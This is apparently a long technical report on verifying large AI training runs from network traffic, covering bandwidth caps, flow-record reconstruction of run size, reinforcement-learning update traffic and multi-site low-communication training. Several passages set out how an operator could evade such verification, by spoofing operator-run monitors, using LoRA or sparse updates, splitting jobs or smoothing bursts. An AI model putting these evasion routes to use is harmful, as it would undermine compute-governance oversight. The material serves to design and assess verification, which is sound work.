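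Lucid, which sells verification technology, estimates that its design would slow the training of such a giant model by a factor of at least 350. The figure comes from the same AI-generated appendix as its traffic estimates, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it. The appendix lowers the estimate to about 140 if two unproven techniques both work, and to as little as 25 if the operator can choose which pods share a router. Lucid therefore recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random. The slowdown also shrinks in proportion as the cap rises, so a cap of 10 gigabits would reduce the factor from 350 to 35.

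### False alarms from loading a model

A pod has to load a model before it can serve users, and that transfer can look like training if only bytes are counted. In the Azure test, loading the text model exceeded the 1-megabyte limit before the first request arrived. Under Scher and Thiergart's limit, the example model would take 74 days to load, so no operator could accept the limit without exceptions.

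Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that opens a fast link occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. The example run completes about 14,500 steps in that time, so one opening would help ordinary training little. It would help low-communication training more, because a gradient is the same size as the model and any opening that lets the model through would also let a gradient through.

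The direction of a transfer can help distinguish a model load from training, because a model load only brings data in, while pods that train together also have to send gradients out. A verifier could allow large incoming transfers and strictly limit outgoing ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest passing every model through a server the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the pod is allowed to receive it. This would be safer than an exception based on volume alone, but the operator would have to let someone else's equipment handle its most valuable files.

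### Other ways around a volume limit

Some kinds of training need little bandwidth. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the operator leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If the added set is 0.1% as large as the example model, its gradient takes 0.8 gigabytes instead of 800. Exchanging it every 11.9 seconds would need about 67 megabytes a second in each direction, which is within Lucid's cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list LoRA among the methods that might defeat a limit, but they didn't test it.

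They also call their prototype "trivially spoofable". The monitoring program runs on the operator's machines, so the operator controls both the measurement and the report. They think an average developer could easily falsify the results. Measurements on separate hardware would be harder to falsify, and they cite a 2026 prototype by Amodo that limits bandwidth with dedicated network processors.

Work that is neither standard training nor standard inference could cause false alarms. Developers use a large share of their accelerators for experiments, whose traffic may resemble training or inference. Scientific simulations such as weather models may also exchange a lot of data without training anything. The Azure test included neither experiments nor simulations, and it used models small enough for one or two accelerators. Nobody has yet published a comparable test on a production-size cluster.

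### Reinforcement learning

The volume gap is least reliable for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Copies of the model on one set of accelerators generate the attempts, known as rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. A second set, the trainer, uses the scores to update the model's parameters and sends the new parameters to the first set.

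Generating rollouts is inference, and it takes most of the time in a reinforcement learning step. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 12,202 seconds of rollout generation per step, or 87% of the step time, for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that interconnect limits might lose their effect if generating data came to dominate the cost of training.

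The accelerators that generate rollouts don't exchange gradients. The finished rollouts are small, and *RollArt* (2025) identifies the periodic delivery of new parameters as the main traffic between these accelerators and the ones that train the model. Sending a complete copy each time would still be noticeable. One copy of a 32-billion-parameter model is 62 gigabytes, and in a run spread over several regions each delivery took 14 minutes on average.

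Several groups have found that complete copies are unnecessary, because few parameters change from one step to the next. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After each step, about 99% of the parameters were identical in BF16, the two-byte number format that most systems use to run a model. Rounding to BF16 usually erases a change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value, and reinforcement learning makes very small changes because larger ones make it unstable. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which the small changes add up, and a parameter needs to be sent only when its rounded value changes.

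Other measurements agree fairly well. Jiang and Li's group found that 0.6% to 1.2% of parameters changed per step early in the training of six open models, and about 2% later in two of them. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) reports less than 2% for two models on four sets of tasks, and *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that often less than 1% change. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, 2.56%, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

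Sending only the changes greatly reduces the traffic. In live runs over the public Internet, Miahi and Belilovsky's system sent about 108 megabytes per update instead of 14 gigabytes. Dividing the size of an update by the time between updates gives the average rate at which one copy of the model receives data:

| Model | Complete copy | Changes only | Time between updates | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
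| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 108 MB | 50 s | 2.2 MB/s |
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 202 MB | 45 s | 4.5 MB/s |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | about 48 GB | 3.9 hours | 3.4 MB/s |

The first two rows use update sizes from Miahi and Belilovsky and from Ruan and colleagues. Miahi and Belilovsky assume the 50-second interval in their bandwidth calculations, and Ruan and colleagues report that generating rollouts takes 45 seconds. The third row is an estimate that combines Kimi K2's step time with a NeMo-DCR test in which the changes to a 120-billion-parameter model were 2.4% of the size of a complete copy. That test deliberately changed 3% of the parameters, more than real training usually does, so the true rate may be lower.

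All three rates are above the two stricter limits and far below Lucid's. For the trillion-parameter model, sending an update would take about 6 minutes under Lucid's cap, which hardly matters in a step of nearly four hours. At 1 megabyte a second it would take 13 hours, making each step more than four times as long if nothing else happened during the transfer. At Scher and Thiergart's limit it would take over four days. A strict cap could still slow this kind of training, but it would also block much of the image traffic that Lucid wants to allow.

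A trainer spread over several pods is easier to detect because it still has to exchange nearly full gradients. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the gradient's values were not zero. The trainer exchanges gradients less often than in ordinary training, however. If the trillion-parameter model's trainer exchanged one 2-terabyte gradient per step, it would average about 143 megabytes a second in each direction, just above Lucid's cap. Some methods make several exchanges per step, which would raise the figure.

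Miahi and Belilovsky also reduced the traffic between trainers by combining DiLoCo with their rounding rule. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each trainer sent 1.77 gigabytes per exchange instead of 30.5 gigabytes. They estimate that keeping the accelerators busy 90% of the time would take about 2.6 gigabits a second between trainers, but only 0.2 gigabits a second to deliver new parameters to the machines that generate rollouts. Lucid's cap would slow the trainers and leave the rollouts almost unaffected. Miahi and Belilovsky tested the combined method only on mathematics problems and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the savings may differ for larger models.

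Companies already spread this work over distant sites. Ruan and colleagues report that the software company Cursor trained its Composer 2 model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, on accelerators in three regions. A verifier who measured traffic only at the sites that generated rollouts could mistake them for an ordinary inference service.

The timing of weight updates might still reveal that a pod is generating rollouts for training. A serving pod normally loads a model once and keeps it for days or weeks, while a rollout pod receives new weights after every training step, at about the same time as the other rollout pods. To find this pattern, a verifier needs to know the time and destination of each transfer, because users uploading pictures could produce the same total volume. Some systems also mix the two kinds of work, so the same machines may serve users one hour and help train a new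 model the next. *ROSE* (2026) describes a design that borrows accelerators from a public service to generate rollouts and returns them when more users arrive.

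## Reading the size and structure of a training run from flow records

Byte counts can show that a cluster is probably training a model, but not how large the model is or how the operator has divided the work. Because training repeats nearly the same transfers at every step, an observer with flow records from the cluster's internal links can reconstruct the layout of a run and estimate its parameters, tokens and total computation. These estimates can be close if the observer knows a few facts about the training software. Without those facts, the estimated model size can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

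### From flow records to jobs and timelines

LLMPrism, the system that Jiang, Ren and colleagues built for a cloud provider, reconstructs training runs without needing anything from the customers. It first groups the machines that exchange data into jobs, then works out how each job divides its model, rebuilds a timeline for each accelerator, and looks for delays and faults.

In the example run, each machine has eight accelerators and uses tensor parallelism across them. Sixteen machines form a pipeline that holds one copy of the model, so each copy is split into 128 shards. The 8,192 accelerators train 64 copies in parallel.

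The first stage, finding the jobs, depends on what an address stands for. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Tsinghua University and Alibaba Cloud, explains that data centres for large models typically give each accelerator its own network card, so an address usually means one accelerator. Many of these data centres connect the first card of every machine to one set of switches, the second card to another set, and so on. Data for an accelerator with a different number first moves to the matching accelerator inside the sending machine, so only cards with the same number exchange data over the network. The example run would therefore appear in the records as eight separate groups of 1,024 addresses. A provider can join the groups because it knows which eight cards share a machine, but an observer without that information might count eight smaller jobs.

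The second stage separates the data-parallel pairs from the pipeline pairs. If the example operator feeds the pipeline one text of 8,192 tokens at a time, each accelerator makes about 30 transfers of 34 megabytes each to the next pipeline stage during each training step. Its gradient exchange with the other copies of the model totals 12.3 gigabytes, mostly in a burst near the end of the step.

Pipeline and gradient traffic also differ in shape. Ye, Liu and colleagues profiled one training step of a 7-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026). Pipeline traffic switched on and off, with a constant data rate while on, and gradient traffic rose and fell in steps. The last pipeline stage finishes its backward pass first, so it starts exchanging gradients while the earlier stages are still computing. An observer can tell from this order which machines hold the first and last layers.

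The timeline in the third stage comes from the start and end times of the transfers. A gradient exchange marks the end of a step, a pipeline transfer marks when one machine hands a small batch to the next, and the gaps between transfers are mostly computation. Jiang, Ren and colleagues report that the reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3% on their production platform, which would be an error of up to about 36 milliseconds in the example run's 11.9-second step.

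For the fourth stage, a provider can compare each step with earlier steps and each accelerator with others doing the same work. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes a simpler check. Nvidia's switches can spread traffic evenly over all parallel links, so an uneven load points to a fault or a wrong setting. This spreading also means that a monitor on one link records only a share of each flow. If the spreading is even, an outside observer can scale that share up to estimate the whole flow.

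Someone checking an operator's claims would look for other irregularities. A long pause may be a crash, and a change in the size of the data-parallel groups means the operator has added or removed accelerators.

### Structure from data rates alone

SkeletonHunter works with less information. Alibaba Cloud runs customers' training jobs in containers, which are isolated software environments, and it can't log individual connections there without changing the customers' software. Liu and colleagues therefore used only the amount of data that each network card carried every second. They inferred the structure as follows:

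1. A Fourier transform over short windows turns each card's data rates into a profile of how often its bursts recur.
2. A clustering program groups cards with similar profiles. Cards in one group probably serve the same shard in different copies of the model, because those accelerators do the same work on different text.
3. The program keeps the groups as equal in size as possible. The typical group size must divide the total number of cards evenly, and no group may contain two cards from the same machine.
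4. The group size gives the number of copies, and dividing the total by it gives the number of shards. Small shifts in the timing of the bursts give the order of the pipeline stages.

For the example run, this should produce 128 groups of 64 cards.

Liu and colleagues wanted the structure to help them test the network for faults. In a job with 512 accelerators, each accelerator exchanges data with only nine others, so the paths to the rest don't need testing. With 2,048 accelerators, testing only the paths in use took 25 seconds, compared with 34 minutes for testing every path. Over six months in 2024, on a cloud with more than 40,000 accelerators, SkeletonHunter found 4,816 network failures with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall.

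Those percentages measure how well the system finds failures. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the inferred structure was right. The results are indirect evidence that it usually was, because a badly wrong structure would have left some failing paths untested. However, Liu and colleagues learned of missed failures only when customers complained. They also say the method can fail when customers are debugging or use a new kind of parallelism.

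### Repetition in training traffic

Both systems depend on repetition, and there is good evidence for it. In *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding*, Long, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied contention patterns. A contention pattern is a set of flows that compete for the same links, together with the links they use. In a recording of an 18-billion-parameter GPT model training on 256 Nvidia A100 accelerators, they counted 65,870 patterns, of which only 1,488 were distinct. Each distinct pattern occurred 44 times on average.

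The flows also ran at stable rates 98.8% of the time in the recording and more than 99% of the time in simulations of dense models. The figure was about 97.5% for mixture-of-experts models, because the exchanges between experts are less regular. Long and colleagues could skip the repeated and steady parts of a simulation, which made it up to 744 times faster and changed the results by less than 1%.

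Training traffic repeats, so an observer may be able to learn about a month of training from a few minutes of records. But the recording covers only one model on a modest number of accelerators. Long and colleagues also warn that traffic repeats less on public clouds, where many customers share the network.

Finer measurements may reveal something about the model's layers. Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, recorded the traffic from training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million parameters. The number of bursts in each step was related to the number of layers, and the size of the bursts to the number of parameters in each layer. Such measurements would probably reveal less about a large language model, because most of its layers are the same size.

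The rhythm may weaken for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Varble and Soundar (2026) explain in *AMD Instinct Network Traffic, Congestion Trends, and Harmonics in Scale-Out Networks*, a post on the chip maker AMD's blog, that synchronised bursts cause congestion. They plan to look at techniques that randomly shift the timing of exchanges. They also call Fourier analysis of network traffic an open research area, although SkeletonHunter had been using it in production since March 2024.

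### Working the example run backwards

Suppose an observer has complete flow records for the example cluster and has identified the groups. Each data-parallel group has 64 members, so the job has 8,192 / 64 = 128 shards. In each step, every accelerator sends 12.3 gigabytes to its neighbour in the group. If the group uses a ring all-reduce, each member sends 2 × 63/64 times the size of its gradient, so

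12.3 GB / (2 × 63/64) = 6.25 GB of gradients per accelerator.

At two bytes per value, that is 3.125 billion parameters, and 128 shards make a model of 400 billion.

The pipeline traffic gives the number of tokens. Between layers, the model describes each token with a fixed number of values, called the hidden width. In the example it is 16,384, the same as in Llama 3.1 405B, so each token takes up 2 × 16,384 = 32,768 bytes. In each step, the eight accelerators of one machine together send 8.19 gigabytes forward to the next machine:

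8.19 × 10^9 / 32,768 ≈ 250,000 tokens for each copy of the model.

With 64 copies, that makes 16 million tokens a step. The gradient burst recurs every 11.9 seconds for 30 days, which gives about 218,750 steps and 3.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is 8.4 × 10^24 operations.

The observer can compare this with what the hardware could have done. The flow records show the number of accelerators and the length of the run, but the observer has to get the accelerators' speed and utilisation from elsewhere. At the example's rated speed and 40% utilisation, the hardware could have done about 8.5 × 10^24 operations.

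The two results agree because the example uses consistent figures. In a real case they would differ, and the observer could use the size of the gap to judge how far to trust the assumptions. If the rated speed is right, the hardware could perform at most 2.1 × 10^25 operations, at 100% utilisation, so any higher estimate must be wrong.

The rule of six operations per parameter per token holds up well on real hardware. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s. The researchers ran a standard benchmark on it, training a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and reported both tokens and operations per second. They hadn't submitted the results for official verification.

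| Accelerators | Tokens a second per accelerator | 6 × parameters × tokens | Reported operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 708 | 743 trillion | 757 trillion |
| 512 | 758 | 796 trillion | 815 trillion |
| 768 | 714 | 750 trillion | 711 trillion |

The rule is within about 2% in the two smaller tests and 6% in the largest. The hardware estimate would have been much further off. An observer who assumed the example run's speed and utilisation would have expected 400 trillion operations a second, about half the true figure. Konishi and colleagues calculated utilisation against the H100's rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 1,979 trillion operations a second, while the example's 10^15 is roughly the H100's speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Flow records don't directly show which precision the accelerators use.

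### How the unknowns spread the estimate

Every step of the backward calculation assumes something about the training software. The assumed hidden width is one of the smaller sources of error. A standard dense language model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so an observer who knows the parameter count can estimate the width by guessing the number of layers. For 400 billion parameters, a guess of 80 layers gives a width of about 20,400, and a guess of 160 layers gives about 14,400. If the true figure is 16 million tokens per step, the resulting estimates range from 12.8 to 18.2 million.

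Wrong assumptions about the gradient exchange cause larger errors in the estimate of the model's size. The table shows how the estimate changes if the example operator trains the same model in a different way while the observer still assumes two-byte gradients and an ordinary ring all-reduce. The last column gives the utilisation that each estimate would imply.

| What the operator does | Gradient and parameter traffic per accelerator and step | Parameters inferred | Implied utilisation |
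|---|---|---|---|
| As the observer assumes | 12.3 GB | 400 billion | 40% |
| Exchanges gradients at four bytes per value | 24.6 GB | 800 billion | 57% |
| Shards all parameters across the copies | 18.5 GB | 600 billion | 49% |
| Lets the switches add up the gradients | 6.25 GB | about 200 billion | 29% |
| Compresses the gradients 100-fold | 0.12 GB | 4 billion | 4% |

The implied utilisation changes less than the inferred model size because two errors partly cancel. An observer who overestimates the parameter count also overestimates the model's width, and so underestimates the number of tokens in the pipeline traffic. Doubling the parameter count by mistake raises the estimate of total operations by only about 41%.

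This makes the total more reliable than the size of the model, but the hardware comparison less sensitive. An observer would recognise a utilisation of 4% as a mistake, but 29%, 49% and 57% are all believable. Models of 200 to 800 billion parameters would still be plausible after the comparison. Timing can narrow this range, because full sharding also causes traffic during the forward pass and a plain all-reduce does not.

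Wrong assumptions about the pipeline can cause larger errors. In the SAKURAONE benchmark, each accelerator held six separate groups of layers, so every token passed through the whole pipeline six times. An observer who assumed one pass would count six times as many tokens as there were. In this arrangement, the last stage also sends data back to the first. Flow records would show that loop, but not directly how many times each token goes around it. A similar error arises if all eight accelerators in a machine send the complete activations instead of an eighth each. In the example, either mistake would imply a utilisation far above 100%, so the hardware comparison would reveal it.

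When the same benchmark used 256 accelerators, Konishi and colleagues profiled one of them and found that pipeline transfers took 91% of its time in communication routines, while the gradient all-reduce took 4%. An observer therefore can't assume that most communication is gradient exchange. These shares of time may include waiting, so the shares of bytes could differ.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Gradients cover all of DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion, so an observer who multiplied the total by the number of tokens would overstate the computation 18-fold. The all-to-all exchanges between experts would show that the model is a mixture of experts. The observer could then estimate the parameters used per token by dividing the total computation, inferred from the hardware, by six times the number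 of tokens.

The number of accelerators multiplied by the time they worked together is therefore often the most dependable figure, and it needs the least traffic analysis. If utilisation was between 30% and 60%, the example run took between 6.4 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 operations. That range is too wide for applying some rules. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which falls within the range.

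To count the time a run took, an analyst must know which jobs belong to it. On SAKURAONE, 73.5% of accelerator time went to jobs that users cancelled. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers often set a high limit on the number of steps and stop a run once the model no longer improves. A job that ends early may therefore be a finished model, an abandoned attempt or the first part of a run that continues later. Small jobs clutter the records but use little computation; jobs on a single machine made up 76.9% of all jobs and used 1.8% of the accelerator time.

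### What slow counters and shared switches hide

Many operators keep only counters of the bytes each port has carried, and read them at fixed intervals. The length of the interval determines how much of the training run's structure is visible in the readings.

Readings taken every second would clearly show the example run's 11.9-second rhythm, but they would understate the speed of its bursts. At its full speed of 50 gigabytes a second, a card sends 12.3 gigabytes in a quarter of a second, so a one-second reading would show about a quarter of the true speed, or less if the burst fell across two readings. Alibaba's records have this problem. They show peaks of about 15 gigabits a second on cards that, according to Liu and colleagues, were sending at close to their full speed of 200 or 400 gigabits a second.

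SAKURAONE's counters are read about every 60 seconds, and the example run completes five steps in that time. Measuring the period of a regular signal reliably requires more than two samples per cycle, so these counters could only measure steps longer than about two minutes. In the example, an accelerator in the middle of the pipeline would send about 73 gigabytes a minute, with little variation between readings. A model half as large that completed its steps twice as fast could produce nearly the same reading. The counters also combine gradient and activation traffic into one total, so an observer cannot use them to estimate parameters and tokens separately.

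Short bursts disappear at this resolution. In the ResNet-50 recordings, traffic in a 5-millisecond window could reach 60 times the average. Konishi and colleagues say their own readings may underestimate peak traffic because they miss such bursts.

In one of Konishi and colleagues' jobs, which ran on 64 machines, all eight network ports of the busiest machine peaked at about 22.6 gigabytes a second. In another, on 32 machines, six ports peaked at 18.9 gigabytes a second and the other two at only 8. Measurements inside the machine showed the same imbalance, so it was not a counting error. Konishi and colleagues don't identify a cause, and an outside observer could not have told from the counters whether the imbalance was a fault or a deliberate feature of the job.

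Switch counters are harder to interpret because they add up everyone's traffic. SAKURAONE has two halves, each with its own switches, and the researchers had switch data for only one half. The 64-machine job used both halves, so they saw only part of its traffic. The 32-machine job shared its switches with a six-machine job. Traffic between machines and switches varied between 255 and 627 gigabytes a second within a few seconds, and the researchers couldn't divide it between the two jobs, even though the cluster had a single customer and a single project, and its operators had the job schedule.

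Flow records avoid this mixing because they contain addresses. They can still lose the timing if the collector combines repeated transfers between the same two cards into one long record.

### Periodic traffic as evidence of training

A regular rhythm suggests training, but other kinds of work can have one too. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three rules for recognising training from a site's electricity use, including on five loads that were not training but rose and fell in a similar way. One was a repeating calculation unrelated to machine learning, and another was an inference service whose requests came in waves about once a second. Every rule classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. Two of the rules also missed about half the cases of asynchronous training, in which accelerators don't wait for each other at every step.

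Flow records should identify training more reliably than power measurements, because they also show which accelerators exchange data. Waves of user requests would not produce 128 rings of 64 accelerators that each pass on 12.3 gigabytes. A scientific simulation is harder to rule out, because its exchanges may be just as regular.

Some training doesn't have the expected structure. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trains the models that select recommendations and advertisements. Dedicated servers store the parameters, and the training machines fetch the ones they need and send back corrections. The messages average 20 kilobytes, and 99% are 50 kilobytes or smaller. This training uses no all-reduce between copies, so the formula for inferring the number of parameters from ring traffic doesn't apply.

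ByteDance uses the same arrangement for inference as for training. Its inference test used 300 parameter servers and 124 other machines, and its training test used 124 parameter servers and 346 other machines. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to check whether corrections are flowing back to the parameter servers, which happens only during training. A tool designed for language models could easily misread both cases, though this matters less to a verifier concerned only with large language models.

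### What the structure leaves out

Even a perfect reconstruction describes only the size and structure of the computation. In SAKURAONE's main project, developers further trained two finished models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, for work on Japanese medical records. Good flow records would have shown that models of about this size were being trained, but not that the training was for medical work.

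The records would also have missed the earlier training. Training a model from random values involves the same steps as further training an existing one, so an observer who counted the operations on SAKURAONE would have left out the computation that Meta and Alibaba had used to train the original models. The count would therefore have been a poor guide to what the resulting models could do. Even when a model is trained from scratch, its capability depends on the number of operations and also on the quality of the data and the training method, which can't be measured from traffic volume.

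### Cooperative and hostile operators

LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter are maintenance tools for cloud providers whose customers want their jobs to run smoothly. Liu and colleagues suggest letting customers switch off the monitoring if they use unusual methods. The providers know how their network is wired and which cards share a machine. SkeletonHunter also uses the number of accelerators the customer has rented, which limits the possible layouts. An outside verifier would have to get these facts from the operator or establish them by inspection, and an operator with something to hide could falsify the facts, the records or the traffic.

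Such an operator might try to disguise the number of accelerators in a job. Scher and Thiergart rate job size as a weak signal for international verification, because a state that controls a whole data centre could split a large job into smaller ones that look harmless. Flow records offer some protection against this, since analysts can use them to group accelerators by the data they exchange instead of relying on the labels in a job schedule. If the parts still exchange gradients over monitored links, the records will show the connection. This protection weakens as the exchanges become rarer or smaller.

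Researchers have tested some other monitoring methods against an operator who tries to disguise the workload. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) classified workloads from physical signals given off by the hardware, and included four ways of making a training run look like something else. The researchers also tested the classifier on an evasion method it had not seen before. They added a second rule to catch training runs that the classifier had labelled as inference, which suggests that some of the disguises worked against the classifier when it was used alone.

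No comparable test of flow records appears to have been published. The accuracy figures for LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter come from customers with no reason to disguise their traffic, so they are little evidence of how either method would perform against an operator with a reason to do so.

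## Detecting a run spread over several sites

The structure of a training run is easiest to observe inside one building, but the largest operators have begun to split runs across several sites. Part of the gradient exchange then travels over long-distance links, where a carrier or an intelligence agency may be able to measure it. The amount of traffic between sites depends almost entirely on the training method. Ordinary training needs hundreds of gigabits a second, while the newest methods may need no more bandwidth than a household broadband connection provides.

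### Why operators split runs

One reason to spread a training run over several sites is electricity. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, summarises a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who concluded that developers could get around the limits of local power grids by training one model at many sites. In their illustration, 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre draw 10 gigawatts in total. The example cluster needs about 8 megawatts, so its operator would need another reason to split it.

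Another reason to split a run is chip supply. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, notes that new generations of chips don't reach every data centre at once and that unused accelerators may be spread across many places. Splitting also limits the damage from breakdowns, because in ordinary training one failed chip can stop the whole cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the paper behind the post, simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. In the simulation, a single synchronised cluster does useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for eight independent groups.

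An operator may also want to keep each site too small for a regulator to notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to breaking up bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit, and notes that an operator could divide a run among several cloud providers in the same way.

Microsoft has built the best-known network for multi-site training. In November 2025 it announced a link between its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart. Each site holds hundreds of thousands of Nvidia accelerators. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the link as an optical network built for AI and separate from general cloud traffic. Microsoft reported laying about 120,000 miles of new fibre in the United States within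 a year.

Microsoft's accounts differ on what the network is for. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a general manager describes several sites supporting a single training job. *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a system that moves many kinds of work between sites, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating training data. The network is therefore good evidence that Microsoft can train one model at both sites, but weaker evidence that it was doing so at any given time.

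### The example run on two sites

Suppose the operator of the example run puts 4,096 accelerators and 32 copies of the model at each of two sites. Each site first adds up its own gradients, then sends the 800-gigabyte total to the other site and receives the other's total in return. This happens at every step:

800 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits / 11.9 s ≈ 540 gigabits a second in each direction.

That figure is an average, and the operator would want a faster link because the accelerators have to wait for any part of the exchange that doesn't overlap with computation. Finishing the exchange in two seconds takes 3.2 terabits a second. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,100 kilometres of fibre in under 6 milliseconds.

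One modern pair of long-distance fibres can carry upwards of 20 terabits a second each way. The average exchange, at 540 gigabits a second, would use less than 3% of that, so an operator that owns fibre has enough capacity. But the exchange adds up to 5.8 petabytes a day in each direction, about 900 times the daily 6.4-terabyte checkpoint backup. A large cloud company might copy petabytes between its data centres anyway, to keep duplicates of its customers' files. For a smaller company, that much traffic between two buildings would need explaining.

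If the sites synchronise only every 500 steps, they exchange 800 gigabytes about every 99 minutes, which averages 1.1 gigabits a second. That is less than twice the rate of the daily backup.

### How low-communication training works

DiLoCo, the best-known method for synchronising so rarely, works in rounds:

1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own text for H steps, exchanging gradients only within the site.
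3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared parameters, and begin again.

With M sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

where θ_start is the shared starting point and θ_m is what site m has after H steps. DiLoCo treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies it with momentum, which means that part of each earlier update carries over into the next. The original experiments found that this gives much better models than simply averaging the sites' parameters.

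DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H but leaves the peaks as high as before, because the whole update still moves at once. Streaming DiLoCo splits the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times while training continues. The latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also removes the need for sites to wait for each other. They send fragments to a central synchroniser, which can proceed without slow or broken sites. Google's experiments used 24 fragments and synchronised each once every 24 steps, so one fragment left each site at every step. In the example run, each fragment would be 33 gigabytes, and the link would carry a fairly steady 22 gigabits a second.

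Bursts of traffic revealed the DiLoCo run that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested on two machines. Streaming smooths out these bursts, which makes a run harder to detect for a verifier who looks for them. The traffic would still count toward a limit on total volume.

Compression reduces the volume further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that sending each value in 4 bits instead of 16 raised a 2-billion-parameter model's prediction error by 0.09%. At 2 bits the error rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%.

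Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, got around this by sending fewer values. Their method, SparseLoCo, divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. Each participant keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next update. The paper gives a compression ratio of more than 146. That figure works out if the uncompressed values take four bytes each:

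(4,096 × 32 bits) / (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146.

Against the two-byte gradients of the example run, the saving is 73-fold. The table applies these methods to the two-site example.

| What each site sends | Amount and interval | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at every step | 800 GB every 11.9 s | 540 Gbit/s |
| Fragments at 4 bits, 24-step cycle | 200 GB every 4.8 min | 5.6 Gbit/s |
| Full update every 500 steps | 800 GB every 99 min | 1.1 Gbit/s |
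| SparseLoCo update every 30 steps | 11 GB every 6 min | 245 Mbit/s |
| SparseLoCo update every 500 steps | 11 GB every 99 min | 15 Mbit/s |

The last row is speculative. Lidin's group synchronised every 30 steps, and nobody has shown that so much compression and such long intervals work together for a model of 400 billion parameters. If the combination did work, the two sites would need less bandwidth to coordinate the run than the 43 megabits a second needed to download its training text.

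### What the savings cost in quality

Google's researchers compared Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight groups of chips, with ordinary training at three model sizes. For the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, the average score on text tests was 68.0% with DiLoCo and 67.8% without it. On image tests, it was 55.3% with DiLoCo and 56.2% without it. The paper's claim that DiLoCo matches ordinary training at every scale is about right for text, but the image scores were lower at all three sizes, by up to 2.1 points. In tests on a small model, quality was slightly lower with 16 groups than with 8.

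A simulation estimated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps. Keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required 198 gigabits a second with ordinary training and 0.84 gigabits a second with Decoupled DiLoCo and 4-bit updates.

Google tested the method in practice by training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Douillard reports that 2 to 5 gigabits a second between regions was enough, and that the run went more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The paper calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company training a large model conventionally would reserve extra bandwidth, and none was reserved for the conventional run. The test is therefore better evidence that the method works over ordinary links than of how much time it saves.

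### The largest runs over the Internet

Google used its own data centres, but other groups have trained models on machines with many owners, connected only by the public Internet. The operation counts below use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
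| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone |
| Example run | 400 billion | 3.5 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 | One operator |

In May 2026, Rahman described Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. It used about a seventeenth of the example run's computation, and about an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The finished model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Llama 2 dates from 2023.

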